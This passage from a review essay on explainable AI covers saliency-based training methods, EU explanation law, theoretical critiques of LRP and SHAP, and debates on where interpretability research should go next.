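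*Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (2022) objects that some recommended actions change the model's decision without changing the situation the model is supposed to predict. The applicant could, for instance, borrow 5,000 dollars from a relative and get the loan without being any better able to repay it. *ICR* therefore requires recommendations to lead to real improvement. This is a serious objection for lenders, who would have to stop relying on any feature that applicants could change this way.

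### Saliency as a training signal

Saliency maps can also be useful without human inspection. In *Beyond the Visual Analysis of Deep Model Saliency*, Bargal, Zunino and colleagues (2022) describe three ways to feed them back into a network, all from the group's earlier papers.

Excitation Dropout changes a standard training technique. Ordinary dropout switches off randomly chosen neurons at each training step, so that the network does not depend too heavily on a few of them. Excitation Dropout prefers to switch off the neurons that contributed most to the correct answer, which forces the network to find other routes. It measures their contributions with Excitation Backprop, a relative of LRP that passes probabilities back through positive weights only. A neuron with share s of the total stays on with probability

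p = 1 − (1 − P)(N − 1)s / [((1 − P)N − 1)s + P]

where N is the number of neurons in the layer and P is the probability when all contribute equally. With four neurons and P = 0.5, a neuron with a share of 0.7 stays on 12.5% of the time, and one with a share of 0.1 stays on 75% of the time.

Bargal and colleagues report accuracy gains of 1% to 5% on four image and video datasets. They compared the method with ordinary dropout and three other variants on the same types of network, a fair set of baselines. The networks also lost less accuracy when the team removed neurons after training. However, each training step needs an extra backward pass and part of another forward pass, and the chapter does not report how much time this adds. The networks, such as AlexNet and VGG16, were already old by 2022.

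The second method tries to make a classifier rely on the object instead of the background. At certain points in training, the researchers check whether the saliency map falls on the object, say a skateboard. If it does, they keep only the activations in the salient region; otherwise, they keep only those in a region that a person has marked. The number of correctly classified images with well-placed saliency rose by 25%, and accuracy on ordinary photographs did not noticeably drop. In a study with human judges, the judges preferred the new model's saliency maps for 67% of the images.

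This comparison is less fair. The new model was trained with human-marked regions and the ordinary one was not, so part of the gain may come from the extra information rather than the use of saliency. The training also directly encourages well-placed saliency. Performance on unfamiliar kinds of image is a better test. Bargal and colleagues report improvement on six of them, including sketches and clip art, but give no figures in the chapter. They also conclude that their strategies need no human feedback, which is hard to reconcile with the marked regions.

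Guided Zoom works at prediction time. A classifier of bird species often ranks the right species among its top few candidates but not first. For each candidate, Guided Zoom cuts out the patch of the image that most supports it. A second network, trained on such patches from correctly classified images, checks whether the patch looks like typical evidence for that species. The method then blacks out the patch, repeats the process with the next most important one, and combines the results.

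It improved accuracy on collections of birds, dogs, aircraft and cars, though again the chapter gives no figures. In the chapter's most convincing experiment, a control, the researchers used random patches instead and got about the same results as with the original images alone. The benefit therefore came from using saliency to select the patches, not merely from showing the system more pieces of each image.

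*ECQx* (Becking, Dreyer, Samek and colleagues, 2021) uses LRP to compress networks. Quantisation saves memory by limiting each weight to a few values, for example 16 with 4 bits. The simplest approach rounds each weight to the nearest allowed value. If 0 and 0.1 are the closest options, a weight of 0.04 becomes 0, which removes its connection. In ECQx, the choice also depends on how well the resulting set of values can be compressed and how much relevance LRP assigns to the weight. If a lot of relevance passes through that connection, the weight may become 0.1 instead.

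Becking and colleagues report compressed networks that use 2 to 5 bits per weight, with many weights set to zero, and perform as well as the originals or better. Quantisation alone makes a network smaller, so a fair test of LRP's contribution has to compare ECQx with the same compression method without the relevance scores.

The other research chapters cover explanations in natural language, a rate-distortion method for finding relevant inputs, image generators, two approaches to reinforcement learning, reality checks for interpretations, whale identification, climate science, fairness, and the pragmatics of explanation.

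### What European law requires

Hacker and Passoth (2022), in *Varieties of AI Explanations Under the Law*, consider explanation from the perspective of those who may be obliged to provide it. They mainly argue that different areas of law require different kinds of explanation because they use explanations for different purposes. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, an explanation should enable people to exercise their rights, for instance by contesting a decision. Contract, tort and banking law focus more on technical explanations that help a company check its system and limit its risks.

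They also examined the European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act. Its Article 13 required high-risk systems to be transparent to their "users", which in the draft meant the organisations using them. A bank would have received information about its credit-scoring system, but the draft gave a rejected applicant no right to an explanation.

The AI Act that the EU adopted in 2024 keeps Article 13 and adds a right to an explanation. Under Article 13, providers must design high-risk systems so that the organisations deploying them can interpret the output, and must supply instructions that cover the system's accuracy and limitations. Article 86 lets people affected by certain high-risk decisions ask the deploying organisation for an explanation, a right that Dirutigliano and Baldini describe as explicit. According to *Déjà vu?* (2025), the explanation must cover the system's role in the procedure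 and the main elements of the decision. The GDPR instead gives people "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions, and *Déjà vu?* concludes that the two laws complement each other.

For the loan applicant, this could mean learning that the bank relied on a score and that low savings weighed against the application. Article 86 does not require the bank to work out that a 10,000-dollar raise would be enough, so the recourse Karimi and colleagues propose goes further than the law.

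Under the 2024 Act, both articles were to apply from 2 August 2026 to uses such as credit scoring. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 13, until December 2027 at the latest for these uses. The proposal did not change the date for Article 86, so on that timetable the right to an explanation has applied since August 2026. The starting date of Article 13 depends on the postponement.

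Existing XAI methods may not be good enough to meet these duties. In *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (2024), Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues derived requirements from several fields of European law, including data protection and product liability. Like Hacker and Passoth, they found that each field needs different properties. They concluded that current methods do not fully meet any field's requirements, especially in showing that an explanation is correct and how confident one can be in it.

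## How the volume was received and how its ideas have fared

Researchers have cited the overview chapter steadily. OpenAlex, an open index of research papers, listed 351 citations of it by April 2026, including 93 from 2023, 114 from 2024 and 100 from 2025. Crossref, another citation service, listed only 29 citations of the editorial by February 2026. The two services count differently, so the comparison is rough, but the wide gap suggests that readers wanted the overview's guide to existing methods more than the editorial's programme for new ones.

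Online attention was modest. Altmetric, which tracks mentions of research, lists 137 accounts that mentioned the book. It classes 89 as members of the public and 44 as scientists. Only 20 accounts mentioned the overview by Holzinger and colleagues, and half of those were in Germany or Austria, where four of the overview's five authors worked.

José Hernández-Orallo reviewed the 2019 predecessor in *Computing Reviews* and recommended it to anyone looking for the key techniques. *xxAI* seems to have had no comparable signed review. Critical responses appeared instead in research papers, one of which directly disputed the overview.

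### The theory behind LRP

Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, quote the overview's praise of LRP as trustworthy and robust because of its theory, Deep Taylor Decomposition (DTD). DTD expands each neuron's relevance around a "root point", where the relevance is zero. Each input's share of the relevance is its weight times its distance from the root point.

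The difficulty is that a neuron has many root points. For example, a neuron with weights 1 and 2 and inputs 2 and 1 has an output of 1·2 + 2·1 = 4. Its output reaches zero at (0, 0), at (1.2, −0.6) and everywhere else on the line through these two points.

| Root point | Share of the first input | Share of the second input |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1 · (2 − 0) = 2 | 2 · (1 − 0) = 2 |
| (1.2, −0.6) | 1 · (2 − 1.2) = 0.8 | 2 · (1 + 0.6) = 3.2 |

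Both explanations add up to 4 and correspond to published LRP rules, but one counts the inputs equally while the other counts the second four times as much as the first. The method's developers recommend particular rules for particular kinds of layer, and in 2019 they also advised asking people which explanation they find easiest to understand. Sixt and Landgraf conclude that there is no principled way to choose.

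They also proved that the problem gets worse when DTD works through several layers. In a typical network, each neuron passes on a positive sum and replaces a negative one with zero. This divides the possible inputs into many small regions, and the network behaves like a linear function within each one. A first-order Taylor expansion is reliable only if the root point lies in the same region as the input. If the root points stay fixed within a region, DTD reduces to the gradient multiplied by the input's distance from the root point, although its developers wanted something more stable than the gradient. If the root points move with the input, their rate of change enters the formula, and a suitable choice of root points can then justify any explanation.

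Sixt and Landgraf tested whether the usual rules at least pick root points from the right region, using 1,000 inputs to a small random network with three layers and ten input dimensions. Each of the four rules sometimes picked points outside that region. For one rule, only about 39% of the root points had the same gradient as the input, which is a minimum requirement. A test on one untrained network can refute a general claim, but it doesn't show how often the rules fail in practice.

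Sixt and Landgraf's other experiment is closer to practice and uses the benchmark that the overview cites in LRP's favour. In this benchmark, a network answers questions about pictures of simple objects. The LRP heatmaps there usually marked the object the question was about. Sixt and Landgraf trained the same type of network and compared 1,000 heatmaps. The heatmap looked the same when they used LRP to explain a wrong answer instead of the right one, and changed only when they changed the question.

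This is because the network's image layers learn together with the part that reads the question, so the question already matches some places in the picture better than others before the last layers choose an answer. A heatmap can therefore highlight the right object without reflecting which answer the network chooses. If a developer retrained the last layers to answer "sphere" instead of "cube", the heatmap would not show the change.

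This result concerns a version of LRP that passes relevance only through positive contributions. Sixt and Landgraf acknowledge that a mixture of rules, proposed by Samek and others in 2020, gives different heatmaps for different classes, but they add that it still responds too little to the later convolutional layers. Binder and colleagues' defence against randomisation tests does not apply here, because this experiment changed no weights. Anyone who uses LRP can repeat the check by computing a heatmap for a second class.

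### What an attribution can hide

A more general result covers SHAP and Integrated Gradients. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) covers every method with two properties usually considered strengths. The first is completeness, the adding-up rule that Integrated Gradients follows, except that the baseline may also be an average over many inputs. The second is linearity, which requires that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model.

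A feature's attribution may not show whether increasing that feature would raise or lower a model's score. For example, a lender's model that uses only income might give a score of 10 at the baseline income of zero and 60 at the applicant's income of 50,000. Completeness fixes the attribution at 50, the difference between the two scores. It is 50 whether the score rises evenly with income, so that a raise would help the applicant, or peaks at 70 for an income of 40,000 and then falls, so that a raise would hurt. Linearity extends the problem to models with many features, because when a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, every feature's attribution can have the same ambiguity.

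The theorem needs two assumptions. Some of the baseline must lie outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about, and the type of model must be flexible enough to form functions made of straight pieces, as ordinary neural networks are. Now suppose a user wants to know whether the output rises or falls with a feature and decides from the attribution alone. Let specificity be the probability of recognising a rising model and sensitivity that of recognising a falling one, each taken for the least favourable model. Then

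specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss already reaches this limit, with 0.5 for both. So without further assumptions about the model, the user has no guarantee of doing better than guessing.

Since this is a worst-case result, Bilodeau and colleagues checked in two ways whether the models people actually train avoid the bad cases. They proved that for curves of the form f(x) = axⁿ − x, with a drawn at random, the sign of the attribution disagrees with the sign of the slope in a quarter to a half of all cases. They also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. One task was to tell whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and the other was to tell whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all.

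SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. LIME and the plain gradient did much better on some of the five tabular datasets. Every method was close to guessing on the three image datasets, but that part of the test was unusually hard because it covered single pixels, whereas people read a heatmap by its regions. The tabular results are more damaging, since loan and medical data are tabular.

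The theorem also has clear limits. If the model is linear, all the tested methods recover its behaviour exactly, and the gradient is reliable for very small changes. For other questions Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model repeatedly on altered inputs. For example, someone who suspects that a watermark affects a diagnosis can vary the watermark and see what happens. For one feature, n random trials never raise a false alarm and detect a real effect with probability of at least

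1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

where ε is the smallest change in output that matters, δ is how far the feature may move, and L is the fastest rate at which the output can change. With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, five trials give 92%. The number grows exponentially with the number of features, however, and ten features varied together take roughly 20,000 trials. Fong's Meaningful Perturbations is among the methods that Bilodeau and colleagues list as working better than SHAP in many experiments, though nobody has proved when it is reliable.

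### Disputes over importance

Other critics object to the Shapley value itself. Suppose a bank approves anyone who has savings or has no debts. An applicant with savings and debts gets the loan, and the savings alone guarantee it. If approval counts as 1, refusal as 0, and all four combinations are equally common, SHAP gives savings 0.375 and debts −0.125. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) would count the debts as irrelevant, because no minimal set of facts that guarantees the decision includes them. The paper presents a decision tree in which an irrelevant feature gets the largest Shapley value. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in yes-or-no functions with any number of variables.

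This falls short of a refutation, because the −0.125 correctly reflects that, under the bank's rule, debts lower the chance of approval for an applicant whose savings are unknown. But it misleads a reader who wants to know which facts settled this decision. How often the difference matters depends on the model. *Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae* (Armoni-Friedmann and Chockler, 2025) compared explanation tools with exact answers, using networks trained to reproduce logical formulas perfectly. Most tools were perfect on linear formulas but less accurate on those with non-linear operators.

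Retraining the same model can also change its explanations. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, discuss a credit model that uses income and the ratio of debt to income, two strongly correlated features. Because either feature can largely substitute for the other, the random seed used in training may determine which one the model relies on. SHAP may then rank income first for about half of the retrained models and the debt ratio first for the rest, so a lender's stated reason for refusing a loan would change with the seed.

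If one good model relies more on income and another more on the debt ratio, a faithful ranking must differ between them, so it cannot be stable, meaning the same for both. A ranking can meet both requirements only by leaving the two features unranked. Caraker and colleagues verified this result in the proof-checking language Lean and found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They recommend averaging the SHAP values of at least 25 separately trained models and reporting a tie where two features are interchangeable. The average describes what such models have in common, which suits a question about the data, but an applicant who asks about a decision still needs an explanation of the model that made it.

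Caraker and colleagues accept that SHAP calculates each model's Shapley values correctly, and say their result is about what any explanation of a single model can offer. Sarpong and Commey take a similar view of attributions in general. They trace failures such as sensitivity to the baseline and disagreement between methods to the assumptions behind each method, and propose a ten-item checklist to get researchers to state these assumptions. A checklist would let a reader of the savings example see which question the numbers were calculated to answer, but it would not remove the limits that Bilodeau and colleagues proved.

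### Where the authors went next

In his April 2023 lecture *Concept-Level Explainable AI*, Samek (2023) returned to the ambiguity of heatmaps. His new example was a laughing face in which either the laugh or the teeth might have mattered to the prediction. He called LRP "XAI 1.0" and presented concept-level explanation as the next stage and *xxAI* as a step towards it.

His example of the new stage was Concept Relevance Propagation, which Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues had introduced in 2022. It runs LRP's backward pass through one channel at a time. A channel is a group of neurons that respond to the same pattern in different parts of the image. For a photograph of an animal, this can give separate heatmaps for the eye, the snout and the fur. To identify a channel's pattern, the method collects the images in which that channel was most relevant, and a person looks for what they share. This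 addresses the ambiguity of the laughing face. But the method still relies on LRP's rules, so Sixt and Landgraf's objections to the choice of rule still apply.

Biecek and Samek, who both co-wrote the overview, questioned the aims of the whole field in *Position* (2024). They divide XAI into two cultures. "BLUE XAI" serves the people a model affects, such as patients and bank customers, and is concerned with trust, law and ethics. "RED XAI" serves developers and researchers who want to find faults in a model or learn something from it. The colours come from computer security, where a blue team defends a system and a red team attacks it. They argue that researchers have neglected RED XAI.

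Their evidence for the neglect is thin, because it is a selection of highly cited review articles from the previous year, with no count or stated cut-off. Their criticism of common assumptions is more substantial. They reject the search for a single best method, because different methods answer different questions, and they deny that every explanation can be checked against a correct one. For instance, if a heatmap misses the tumour a doctor has outlined, the heatmap may be correctly showing a fault in the model.

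Biecek and Samek also object to reviewers who demand user studies for every new method. A debugging tool never reaches patients, so testing it with them would reveal little. Such tools still need testing, though. They themselves want to judge a method by its measurable benefit, which for a debugging tool would mean checking whether developers find more faults with it than without it.

The two also reply to Cynthia Rudin's case against explaining black boxes. They argue that her criticism applies to explanations that reassure users, and that developers should examine every kind of model, including supposedly transparent ones, which they say can become hard to follow with as few as ten parameters. The reply counters the idea that a simple model needs no checking, but it does not establish that the available tools are adequate for that checking. Detecting whether a model relies on a feature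 it should ignore is a typical RED task, and one of the two tasks on which SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than chance.

Some of Biecek and Samek's recommendations avoid this problem. They favour interactive tools that let a developer change inputs and watch the output, much as Bilodeau and colleagues advise. They also suggest comparing several models that perform equally well but work differently, which would expose the unstable rankings that Caraker and colleagues later studied. They warn that companies may keep the best debugging methods secret because better models give them a commercial advantage.

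Others connected with the volume continued to work on its themes. Holzinger and Samek co-wrote a manifesto for "XAI 2.0" with others in 2024. In 2025 Jacob Kauffmann, a co-author of the clustering chapter, and colleagues studied "Clever Hans" effects in unsupervised models, in which a model reaches the right answer for the wrong reasons. The effect is named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's reactions. In the same year, Holzinger asked whether human oversight of AI is still possible.

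### Language models

The overview says little about language models, though it mentions a version of LRP for transformers, the type of network they use. When Biecek and Samek discussed large general-purpose models two years later, they took their two examples from a different line of research, on the internal mechanisms of networks. In one, researchers located where a GPT model stores particular facts and edited them. In the other, researchers worked out how a small network solves a task, in the hope of understanding larger ones. Neither example uses any of the overview's seventeen methods. The closest is TCAV, which also interprets a network's activations.

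One reason for the change is that an attribution divides up a number, such as a class score, while a language model produces a long series of words, each with its own score. A heatmap for every word would give the reader hundreds of pictures without explaining the argument that the words make together.

*A three-Level Framework for LLM-Enhanced eXplainable AI* (2025) adopts the division into RED and BLUE and uses a language model to turn technical explanations into ordinary language for different audiences. This takes up the workshop's old aim of fitting explanations to the people who receive them, but it adds a risk, because fluent text can be equally convincing whether or not the attribution behind it is sound.

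### A claim from 2022

Holzinger and colleagues argued that a human should be kept in the loop because even the best AI algorithms lacked conceptual understanding, and they expected the XAI community to help close this gap. They did not define conceptual understanding or propose a test for it.

In October 2026 OpenAI announced, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, that its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The proof also settles two other central conjectures of mathematical analysis, and every step has been verified in Lean. If conceptual understanding means being able to use abstract ideas well enough to solve problems that had defeated specialists for decades, the 2022 claim is out of date. The advance came from a developer of large models and made no obvious use of the methods in the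 volume.

If the phrase refers to how a system represents an idea internally, the proof does not settle the question. Lean checks that each step follows from the previous ones, regardless of how the steps were produced. Finding out which concepts a model used would require examining its internal workings, as TCAV and Concept Relevance Propagation are meant to do for image classifiers.

The case for keeping a human in the loop depends less on this question than Holzinger and colleagues assumed. A mathematician can accept a machine's proof because a program can check it, but no program can check a tumour diagnosis in that way. A doctor may also know things about the patient that the model wasn't given.
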